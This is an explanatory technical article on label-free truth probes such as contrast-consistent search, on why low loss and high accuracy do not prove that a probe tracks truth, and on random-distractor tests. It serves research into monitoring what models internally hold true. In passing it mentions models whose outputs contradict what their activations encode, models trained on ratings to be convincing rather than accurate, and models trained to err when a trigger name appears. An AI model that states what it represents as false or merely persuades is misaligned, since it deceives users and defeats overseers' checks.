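# Testing whether an unsupervised truth probe tracks truth rather than surface features

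## How a truth probe is trained without labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity on a statement to score how true the statement is. Most truth probes are supervised, meaning that researchers train them on statements people have already labeled true or false. An unsupervised, or label-free, truth probe learns without these labels. It sorts statements into two groups by using a logical property of truth, chiefly that a claim and its denial cannot both be true. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

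The probe may sort statements into two groups by a word, by tone, or by whether a character in the text agrees with them, rather than by truth. If that difference happens to line up with truth in the data, the probe will still score well. Researchers have built a range of tests to catch this, and understanding their purpose requires knowing what the training procedure optimises.

### Activations, directions and probes

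A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then transforms. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, or activation for short. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains why probes usually read the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's activation contains nothing about the words that follow it. In "The earth is round", only the activation for "round" can carry information from the whole sentence, including whether the sentence is true, if the model computes this.

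A direction is a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each entry in the activation φ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, θ·φ, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The hope behind linear probes is that some direction puts true statements on one side and false ones on the other. The probe takes only the activation as input, not the text. It adds a constant b to θ·φ and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, 2.2 becomes 0.9, 0 becomes 0.5, and −1.4 becomes 0.2. Training adjusts θ and b but leaves the language model unchanged.

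Training a probe is routine when the statements are labelled. Levinstein and Herrmann trained on statements labelled 1 if true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and 0 if false, such as "Rome is the name of a country". An optimiser adjusted the probe to bring its outputs closer to these labels.

### Why do without labels

Burns and colleagues started from the fact that a model's output can be false even when its activations contain the right answer. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot optimised for engagement may produce text that is compelling but wrong. Human ratings help only when the raters can tell which answers are correct. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing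 without making it more accurate. Where raters cannot reliably judge the answers, a supervised probe would need labels from the same raters, so its training data would include their mistakes.

In the companion post *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns imagines a model that has learned to predict news articles from their publication dates and has become good at predicting future articles. Nobody could label the claims in those articles. A label-free method treats questions the same way whether or not people can answer them, so Burns takes success on the answerable questions as some evidence that the method also works on the others.

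When people can't grade the answers to a set of questions, they can't check the probe's accuracy on them, and Canavan and colleagues warn that it may fail without anyone noticing. Any confidence in the probe must come from tests on questions with known answers, so it matters a good deal what those tests rule out.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Training starts with a list of yes-no questions without answers. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, which is two copies of the question with opposite answers appended, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. One copy is true and the other is false, but nobody has to label which is which. The language model processes both copies, and the researcher records the activations φ(x+) and φ(x−) at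 the last token.

These two activations also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Normalisation is meant to remove this difference. The researcher averages all the "Yes" activations to get μ+ and all the "No" activations to get μ−, then subtracts each group's mean from the activations in that group, so φ(x+) becomes φ(x+) − μ+ and φ(x−) becomes φ(x−) − μ−.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that each activation is the sum of three parts: c for the content of the question, a for the answer word (added for "Yes", subtracted for "No"), and t for truth (added in a true copy, subtracted in a false one). The "Yes" and "No" copies of a question are then c + a + t and c − a − t if the answer is yes, and c + a − t and c − a + t if it is no. If the dataset holds equally many questions of each kind, t cancels out of the mean of the "Yes" copies and the mean of the "No" copies,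 but a does not. Subtracting each mean from its own set of copies therefore removes a, and the two copies of any question then differ by 2t or −2t. If the answer to every question were yes, the means would contain t in full, and subtracting them would remove truth along with the answer word.

Results on real activations only partly match this argument. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on solutions to school-level maths problems and varied the share of correct ones. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse than those trained on a balanced set, as the argument predicts. Probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better, which the argument does not predict and the researchers found surprising.

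The probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the copy is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ + b)

Training looks for the θ and b that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first part of the loss, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second, the confidence term, is small when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. For a pair with p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x−) = 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is their sum, 0.05.

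| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss needs both terms, because a probe that output 0.5 for every statement would minimize the consistency term, and one that output 0 for every statement would minimize the confidence term. The last two rows show a flaw in the original formula. Rating both copies true gives more than twice the loss of rating both false, though the two are equally contradictory. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this with a symmetric confidence term, the square of the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives both rows a loss of 0.65.

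To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). If p(x+) is 0.9 and p(x−) is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which counts as "yes" because it is above 0.5.

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, and a probe that swaps true and false throughout does as well on the training objective as one that gets everything right. Someone therefore has to choose the sign, meaning which side of the boundary counts as "true". Burns and colleagues computed the test accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, and Canavan and colleagues also chose the sign that scored better. Both procedures use the true labels for one binary decision, and choosing the better sign means that a reported accuracy cannot fall below 50 per cent. Burns and colleagues described a way to avoid this in principle, but did not use it in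 their evaluations. If two statements fall in different groups, one of them must be false, so "both hold" is false and "at least one holds" is true. Where the probe puts these compounds would reveal which group is which.

The starting values of θ are random and sometimes affect the probe's accuracy. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. Schouten and Bloem, in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), ran it from thirty starting points on each of nine datasets with Llama-2-7b. Every run reached 99 per cent accuracy on statements about which country a city is in, but accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 per cent on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

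### The PCA probe and salience

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, the principal component analysis (PCA) probe. It takes the difference between the two normalised activations of each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, which is the unit vector w that maximises the variance of w·[φ(x+) − φ(x−)]. Differences that project above zero go into one group and those below zero into the other. The probe uses no consistency term or probabilities, and its average accuracy was within about a percentage point of CCS's.

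The PCA probe works in the idealised sum above because every difference is 2t or −2t, so only truth varies. More generally, the probe finds truth when truth is salient, where a feature's salience is how much of the variance it accounts for in the activations or in their contrast-pair differences. Truth is not always the most salient feature. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, the top component classified 51 per cent of the city statements correctly, and the second component 97 per cent. The activations contained the information, but the PCA probe missed it because it uses only the top component.

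CCS also favours directions in which the activations are widely spread, for a reason the original paper did not give. A probability close to 0 or 1 requires θ·φ to be large in magnitude, and for a θ of given length, large magnitudes occur along those directions. Schouten and Bloem tested this by removing one term of the loss at a time. On the city statements, the confidence term alone still gave 98 per cent accuracy, and the consistency term alone gave 70. On film reviews the figures were 81 and 60, against 87 for the full loss. So the confidence term, which pulls the probe towards prominent features, contributes more to accuracy than the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation. This fits poorly with the original motivation for CCS, that truth has a logical structure few other features share.

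### Scoring a probe

Researchers score probes on questions whose answers they know. Accuracy is the share of items on which the probe's classification matches the label. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A probe can have a high AUROC and low accuracy. If it gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6, its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that simply asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and that its best lie-detection technique reached 0.88.

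Both measures compare the probe with the dataset's labels, which record what is true of the world. The probe is meant to recover what the model represents as true, and there are no labels for that. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), a restatement of CCS, explicitly treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of the truth of a proposition. If the model has a fact wrong, a perfect probe would disagree with the label and score lower. Burns and colleagues add that the method requires the model to be able to evaluate the statement and to be doing so as it processes the text, and they say it is unclear when that holds.

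A model's output can also differ from the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the right answers from the models' activations.

### What a probe may be following

If a probe trained without labels agrees with the true/false labels 90 per cent of the time, it may be tracking truth, but there are at least three other explanations.

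The probe may be following a surface feature, a property of the wording that can be computed without knowing whether the statement is true, such as its length, a negation word or an added token. Farquhar and colleagues got probes to sort film reviews by a random word they had added to the prompt. If the activations were simply a sum of question features and answer features, that word would cancel out when one copy's activations are subtracted from the other's, because it is the same in both. The activations must therefore also encode some combination of the word and the answer.

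The feature may also carry meaning, like sentiment or political leaning. Schouten and Bloem found an unplanned example in COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is more likely to be the cause or effect of a third. They used a variant of CCS that solves for its directions exactly, and the top direction tracked whether the chosen event was pleasant. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the option "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. The second direction picked the labelled answer 70 per cent of the time. No one had added the sentiment feature to the data; the two options already tended to differ in mood as well as in plausibility.

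Finally, the probe may follow somebody else's opinion. This is harder to rule out by adding more logical constraints to the loss, because a person's opinions obey negation too: someone who thinks a review is positive does not think it negative. Burns expected this problem and guessed that current models represent little more than what a human would say is true. He hoped that a model would represent only a handful of such truth-like features, so that one could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. They also proved that any yes-no property of the questions can reach the minimum of the CCS loss.

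These explanations can be hard to separate even in an experiment designed to separate them. When Farquhar and colleagues added a character's view to each review ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the probes' outputs matched her view instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may have been tracking her opinion, but, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe would give the same results if it only detected a surface feature, such as whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. A useful test needs statements that a probe tracking truth would score differently from a probe tracking any of the alternatives.

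## Why low loss and high accuracy do not identify truth

A label-free probe can have a low training loss and high accuracy on questions whose answers people know, even if it tracks something other than truth. These two results are the usual evidence in favour of such a probe.

### Any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues concerns a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" copy of a question and 1 − h for the "No" copy:

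p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

According to the theorem, this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible value, and its answer to every question is h(q). The proof is by substitution. The consistency term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term becomes min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The averaged estimate that the answer is "yes" becomes [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h.

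Here is the construction on four questions, with h set by coin toss:

| Question | Right answer | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is gold a gas? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, the score expected from guessing, yet its loss is zero. The correct answers (1, 0, 1, 0) are another choice of h that also has zero loss. In fact, all 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four questions have zero loss. With a hundred questions, about 10^30 assignments do.

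Burns and colleagues motivated CCS with the idea that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. The construction shows that even a coin toss h, which has nothing to do with negation, gives a consistent feature when the probe combines it with the answer word. The probe rates a copy true if it ends in "Yes" and h is 1, or if it ends in "No" and h is 0, so it always rates exactly one copy in each pair true. A correct probe applies the same rule with the right answer in place of h, and the loss does not depend on which of the two the probe uses.

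A real probe never reaches zero loss, since the sigmoid function only produces values strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem shows that even when the loss is above zero, the loss alone cannot distinguish truth from other classifications. For any probe p with answers f(q), and any other classification g(q), some probe gives the answers g(q) and has the same loss as p on every question.

To build it, leave both probabilities alone on the questions where f and g agree, and replace each probability with one minus itself where they disagree. Farquhar and colleagues write this with a continuous version of "exclusive or", a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, which equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1. The new probe is then

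p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

Only the questions where f and g disagree need checking:

- The consistency term is the square of p(x+) + p(x−) − 1. The replacement turns this quantity into its negative, which has the same square.
- The symmetric confidence term is the square of the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). The replacement rearranges these four numbers and changes none of them.
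- The averaged estimate changes from, say, 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer flips. (An estimate of exactly 0.5 would stay where it is.)

For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The symmetric formula gives a loss of 0.02 for both. With the original confidence term, the loss would instead fall from 0.05 to 0.02, but only because that term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. If the original answer was right, the wrong answer would then have the lower loss.

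### What decides which probe training finds

Both theorems show only that certain classifiers exist. Farquhar and colleagues say they have not shown that a linear probe can express these classifiers or that training would find them. For example, a coin tossed after the model has processed the questions cannot affect the activations, so no direction could predict the toss for a new question.

Schouten and Bloem point out that probing datasets can easily have fewer examples than an activation has entries. A linear probe can then usually fit almost any split of the training pairs, even one made by coin tosses. Such a probe would fail on new questions, so a low loss on held-out questions rules out a split that the probe merely memorised. It doesn't rule out a feature that the model represents in combination with the answer word. The random words that the probes of Farquhar and colleagues tracked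 were evidently a feature of this kind.

Which of these features a probe learns depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a training procedure settle on one solution when others would fit as well. The prompt, the optimiser and the choice of language model can all contribute to this bias, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of them favours truth. They think the probe learns the most prominent feature. This is consistent with the confidence term favouring directions of high variance, and with CCS and PCA probes making similar predictions. Truth may well be the most prominent feature in a given dataset, but that depends on the dataset and the model, and has to be established by experiment.

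A probe may not need a low loss to be accurate. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, modified the CCS objective and improved accuracy, but according to Farquhar and colleagues, the probes' outputs clustered around 0.5. Such outputs are hard to interpret as a model's confidence in a claim, and the confidence term in the CCS loss would penalise them heavily.

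### Listing the candidates instead of training one probe

Each run of CCS returns one direction and no information about the alternatives. Schouten and Bloem reformulated it so that a single calculation returns a ranked list of directions.

Let u and v be the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" copies along a candidate direction, after normalisation. If we leave out the constant b, the two probabilities sum to one exactly when v = −u, so the consistency term favours directions in which u + v is close to zero. But u + v is also close to zero along any direction in which the activations hardly vary. Every probability is then about 0.5, and the consistency is meaningless. Schouten and Bloem argue that the proper target is relative contrast consistency, meaning that u + v should be small compared with u and v or, equivalently, that u − v should be large compared with them.

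They make the comparison in two ways, by subtraction and by division. Summed over all pairs, the two scores for a direction are:

difference score = Σ(u − v)² − Σ(u² + v²) = −2Σuv

ratio score = Σ(u − v)² / Σ(u² + v²)

The difference score still favours prominent features, but the ratio score doesn't. A pair at 3 and −3 adds 36 − 18 = 18 to the difference score, while a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 adds only 0.02. A pair at 3 and 3 subtracts 18. The ratio score runs from 0, when the two copies always have equal values, to 2, when they always have opposite values, so it would be 2 for the pair at 0.1 and −0.1 as well as the pair at 3 and −3.

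Finding the directions with the highest scores is an eigenproblem. The difference score of a direction w of length one is w·Mw, where M is a matrix computed from the activations. The highest-scoring directions are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the score of its direction. Eigenvectors are the directions that M scales or flips without turning. The calculation needs no labels or random starting point. The ratio version works similarly, with a second matrix for the denominator.

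On datasets where CCS gives the same accuracy from every starting point, both versions match it almost exactly, scoring 99 per cent on the city statements and 87 per cent on film reviews. Both also score 99 per cent on the city statements read at the full stop, where the PCA probe did no better than chance. Where CCS varies from run to run, their accuracy falls between that of its worst and best runs.

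The eigenvalues show whether the contrast pairs isolate one feature. For a dataset of Amazon product reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, as it should be if the two copies differ in only one respect. For COPA, the dataset of likely causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out, one for the sentiment direction and one for the more accurate second direction. The top direction alone scored 53 per cent on COPA, while the best of thirty CCS runs scored 68 per cent. The eigenvalues were closer in size in exactly the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

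Schouten and Bloem also used the method to deliberately look for several features. They wrote each city statement in four versions, naming the right or wrong country, with and without a "not". The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. In a dataset with no negated statements, the first two features would sort every item identically, so comparing accuracy could not distinguish them.

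The list does not show what each direction represents. A large eigenvalue means that the two copies of a question lie far apart on opposite sides, which can happen for sentiment as well as for truth. Schouten and Bloem identified the sentiment direction by reading the COPA items with the most extreme scores, and they needed the labels to learn that the second direction was better. The difference version also returns only perpendicular directions, so if a model represents truth and sentiment along directions that are not perpendicular, the list may not contain either one cleanly. I would hardly call this a test of truth-tracking, but a researcher can use it to find which rival features to test against.

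### What an accuracy figure leaves open

Accuracy is measured against the true/false labels, so it can expose a probe that follows coin tosses. It is much less able to expose a probe that follows a distractor correlated with truth. Suppose some feature of the wording agrees with the truth label on 800 of the 1,000 items in a test set. A probe that tracks only this feature is 80 per cent accurate. A probe that tracks truth but makes errors on a fifth of the items, regardless of their wording, has the same accuracy.

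| Probe | Correct among the 800 where feature and truth agree | Correct among the 200 where they disagree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth, wrong on 20% of each group | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| Reads the feature perfectly | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Reads the feature, wrong on 10% of each group | 720 | 20 | 74% |

If a feature agrees with truth on a share r of the items, and the probe classifies the feature correctly on a share a of both the agreeing and the disagreeing items, the probe's accuracy on truth is ra + (1 − r)(1 − a). When r is 0.5, this accuracy is 50 per cent whatever the value of a, which is why experimenters prefer to assign distractors at random.

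The same arithmetic can count in a probe's favour. If a surface feature agrees with truth on 800 of 1,000 items and the probe gets 900 right, the probe must be right on at least 100 of the 200 items where the feature and truth disagree, so tracking that feature alone can't explain its score. But this argument only rules out features whose agreement with truth someone has measured, and it is better to report accuracy on the disagreeing items directly than to infer it from the total.

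A probe might track what well-informed people believe rather than what is true, and there may be no test items that distinguish the two. People write the labels, so such a probe would agree with them wherever well-informed people are right, and those are the only questions on which anyone can measure accuracy. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent would therefore not help show which of the two the probe tracks.

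### Fixing the sign before the test

Burns and colleagues chose the probe's sign separately for each test set, taking whichever gave the higher accuracy. This adds little to the accuracy of a probe at chance unless the test set is small. If the probe's answers were independent coin tosses, the better of the two signs would average about 52 per cent accuracy on 400 items, the size of most of their test sets, and about 59 per cent on 20 items.

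This rule inflates accuracy more when a probe is systematically wrong. A probe that gets 5 per cent of a test set right is reported as 95 per cent accurate, although it has inverted something closely related to truth. One would expect such inversions under several of the rival explanations. If a probe ignores the word "not", it will sort affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards. If it tracks the answers of a character who is wrong about some topic, it will be backwards on that topic. Choosing the sign separately for each test set can make both failures appear as high accuracy.

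Averages over several datasets have the same problem. A probe might have accuracies of 90, 15, 85 and 20 per cent on four datasets under one fixed sign. Its mean accuracy would be 52.5 per cent, and nobody could use it to sort true from false on a fifth dataset. Choosing whichever sign gives the higher accuracy on each dataset changes the figures to 90, 85, 85 and 80 per cent and raises the mean to 85 per cent.

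The remedy is to choose the probe's sign on one set of items and keep it for all the others. Farquhar and colleagues did this in an experiment with a character who answers wrongly only when a text is about a company. They chose the sign using texts on other topics, so that a probe following the character's answers would show up as inverted on the company texts. Choosing the sign takes very few labels. If a probe is right on 80 per cent of items, a majority vote over fifteen labelled examples picks the wrong sign less than once in 200 tries. The examples can be easy, but the sign then carries over to hard questions only if the probe doesn't invert between easy and hard ones.

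The appendix to the CCS paper describes compound statements that would fix the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "Gold is a gas" in group B. The researcher joins the two with "and" and with "or", then runs both compounds through the model and the probe. The group in which the probe puts the "and" sentence is the false one, and the probe should put the "or" sentence in the other.

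The method requires a model that can evaluate conjunctions. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) later used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method also requires a probe trained on simple statements to treat compound ones the same way, which training does not guarantee. *CCS on compound sentences* sets out to test whether CCS works as well on conjunctions and disjunctions as on simple statements. A small labelled set avoids both requirements and looks like the safer choice when one is available.

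Even when the method works, it determines only the probe's sign. Someone who believes that cats are mammals and denies that gold is a gas will also reject the sentence that joins the two claims with "and" and accept the one that joins them with "or". The method would therefore give a probe that tracked this person's opinions a clear sign, and one that was correct for those opinions.

### Reporting every run

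CCS starts from random values of θ, so two runs on the same activations can end at different features. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This is a reasonable way to discard runs in which the optimiser got stuck, but it is not a justified way to choose between a run that found truth and one that found something else, because the second theorem allows both to have the same loss.

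Farquhar and colleagues trained each probe with fifty random seeds, which set its starting values, and plotted the accuracy of all fifty runs. With random words in the prompts, the CCS results split into two clusters, and a substantial number of runs sorted the reviews perfectly by the inserted word. Reporting a single run would have hidden one of the clusters. Reporting the mean would also have hidden the split. If 25 runs scored 95 per cent and 25 scored 55, the mean would be 75, a score that none of the fifty probes had.

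Median accuracy can also be misleading. On one of Schouten and Bloem's datasets, with activations read at the full stop, thirty CCS runs had a median accuracy of 93 per cent and a maximum of 94, but the worst run scored 48. The lowest scores matter most to anyone who plans to use a probe on questions without known answers, because they will not be able to check whether their run is one of the bad ones.

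## Inserting a random distractor into the prompt

A probe can achieve high accuracy by tracking a distractor that happens to agree with truth on most items. An experimenter can avoid this problem by inserting a randomly assigned distractor, which has no connection with truth, and checking whether a newly trained probe has learned the distractor or truth.

### The procedure

The experimenter picks a feature with two values, such as which of two words ends the prompt, and chooses one at random for each question. Both copies in a contrast pair get the same value, so the feature alone cannot indicate which copy is true. The experimenter then trains the probe from scratch on the altered prompts and measures two accuracies on the same items. Truth accuracy is the share of items on which the probe agrees with the right answer, and distractor accuracy is the share on which it agrees with the inserted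 feature. Neither value of the distractor naturally corresponds to "true", so a distractor accuracy of 0% shows the same dependence as one of 100%.

The probe must be retrained on the altered prompts, since a probe trained on clean prompts might do badly on altered ones just because the text is unfamiliar. Retraining shows which feature the training procedure learns when both truth and the distractor are available.

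| What the probe reads | Truth accuracy | Distractor accuracy | Agreement with the exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The distractor | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The exclusive-or of the two | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Nothing related to either | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The exclusive-or of two yes-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose each prompt contains a film review and ends in "Banana" or "Shed". A probe that tracked the exclusive-or might label a review positive if it was positive and ended in "Shed", or negative and ended in "Banana". Its accuracies on truth and on the distractor would be the same as those of a probe that had learned nothing, so the last column is worth computing. A real probe's accuracies can also fall between those in the rows. A probe that gave truth and the distractor equal weight would be right about both when they agree and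 at chance when they disagree, so it would score 75 per cent on each.

Farquhar and colleagues gave each value of the distractor to a random half of the questions. This leaves a small accidental correlation between the distractor and truth. With 400 questions, a probe that detected only the distractor would typically score two or three points above or below 50 per cent accuracy on truth. Grouping the questions by right answer and giving each value to a random half of each group removes the correlation. The experimenter also needs a control run on prompts that are identical except that they lack the distractor, because harmless changes of wording can shift a probe's accuracy too.

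### "Banana" and "Shed"

The main experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. The standard prompt contains a review followed by a statement that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added a full stop and then "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They trained CCS and PCA probes and used k-means to sort the contrast-pair differences into two clusters. They ran each method with fifty random seeds.

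All three methods had high truth accuracy on the standard prompts. With the added words, truth accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and the PCA and k-means classifiers sorted the reviews by their final word. The group of CCS runs described earlier that did not follow the final word apparently had not found the review's sentiment either, since truth accuracy was at chance. The activations still contained information about sentiment. In a plot of their three directions of greatest variance, the reviews formed clear groups by final word and fainter ones by sentiment.

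Results on other datasets and models varied. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about a passage, Chinchilla's probes behaved much as they did on film reviews, although their truth accuracy was modest even without the distractor words. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick the topic of a text from two options, the top principal component corresponded to the right answer and the second to the distractor word. The PCA and k-means classifiers therefore still predicted the right answer well, while some CCS runs tracked the right answer and others tracked the distractor word.

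T5-11B, an older model with 11 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern to Chinchilla on film reviews and BoolQ, but with lower accuracies. Its probes were near chance on DBpedia throughout, so we can't tell from that run whether the words distracted them. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the same model further trained to follow instructions, was more resistant. Its unsupervised probes could still recover the right answers, although some CCS runs found the inserted word.

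*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the film-review experiment on six smaller models, using pairs of random words. In Mistral-7B, CCS probes averaged 53 per cent truth accuracy over fifty runs and PCA probes 51 per cent, while a supervised probe reached 94 per cent, so the basic finding holds beyond Chinchilla.

The fall in truth accuracy is harder to interpret because the probes read the last token, which in the altered prompts is part of the distractor. Some of the fall could come from this change in reading position rather than from competition between the two features. Appending the same word to every prompt would measure this effect separately. The change in position would not explain the high distractor accuracy, though, which is the more important half of the result.

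### How a shared word can separate two copies

Both copies of a question end in the same random word, so a probe can use that word to tell them apart only by combining it with the answer word, as in the coin-toss construction. Let s be +1 if a copy's answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let d be +1 if the random word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed". The product s × d is a numerical form of exclusive-or: it is +1 when s and d match and −1 when they differ.

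| End of the prompt | s | d | s × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The two copies of any question have opposite values of s × d. A probe that rates a copy true when s × d is +1 is therefore perfectly consistent, even though it labels every "Banana" review positive and every "Shed" review negative, regardless of the review's content.

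The idealised sum that explained normalisation can be extended to show when this happens. Let r be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. A copy is true when its answer matches the review, so its truth value is s × r. Suppose that the activation for a copy is

c + s·a + d·b + (s·r)·t + (s·d)·m + (s·r·d)·k

Here c is the content of the review, and the other letters are directions: a for the answer word, b for the inserted word, t for truth, m for the combination of answer word and inserted word, and k for the combination of truth and inserted word. Subtracting the "negative" copy from the "positive" one cancels c and b, and normalisation removes a. This leaves

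2(r·t + d·m + r·d·k)

A probe along t measures truth, one along m measures the distractor, and one along k measures the exclusive-or of the two, corresponding to the first three rows of the table of ideal outcomes. Normalisation removes neither t nor m, because each averages to zero over all the "positive" copies.

If the three directions are perpendicular, the variance of the differences along each is four times its squared length, and the PCA probe picks the longest. With lengths of 2 for t, 3 for m and 1 for k, the variances are 16, 36 and 4, so the probe classifies every item by the inserted word. If m shrinks to 1.9, its variance drops to about 14, and the probe classifies every item by truth. A small change in salience can therefore move a PCA probe from complete failure to complete success. Laurito and colleagues give a more general derivation that covers other ways of combining two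 features. They conclude that a probe along any of the leftover directions will have a low CCS loss, and that CCS is biased towards the most salient one.

### Do models represent such combinations?

This account works only if the model represents the combination along its own direction. If the model had directions only for s and d, the four prompt endings would sit at the corners of a square, and endings with the same value of s × d would be at opposite corners. No straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, so no linear probe could recover the combination.

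Sam Marks, who has studied how models represent true and false statements, doubted that models do this for arbitrary pairs of features. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so representing them all would take a great deal of capacity. It would also make the success of ordinary supervised probes hard to explain. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect feature A on texts that never have feature B. On those texts, A is indistinguishable from "exactly one of A and B", but on texts that have B, the two are opposites. If both were equally salient, the probe would learn an even mixture of them, and its accuracy would drop to chance on texts with B. In practice, supervised probes often keep much of their accuracy on new kinds of text.

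Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that the team had seen such combinations in unpublished plots and that computing them is useful to a model. If A, B and their exclusive-or each have a direction, later layers can get any yes-no function of A and B from a weighted sum. For example, "A and B" is half of (A + B − (A exclusive-or B)). The exclusive-or is especially useful when a "Yes" or "No" follows a statement, because whether that answer is right depends on how it combines with the truth of the statement. Shah did not claim that models represent every combination, and he expected single features to be more prominent than combinations, in which case ordinary probes would mostly find the single feature and generalise well.

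Marks then ran experiments that he expected to prove Shah wrong, but the results supported Shah. He took statements about which country a city is in, with and without "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. In Llama-2-13B, a supervised linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, though the model has no obvious use for this fact. Marks also subtracted the means of the negated and affirmative statements separately, much as CCS does with its two sets of copies. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the combination. He got similar accuracies for texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", which is close to the disputed experiment. When he shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better on the combination than one that only detected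 whether either feature was present. The combination therefore seems to result from training rather than being present by chance in any large network.

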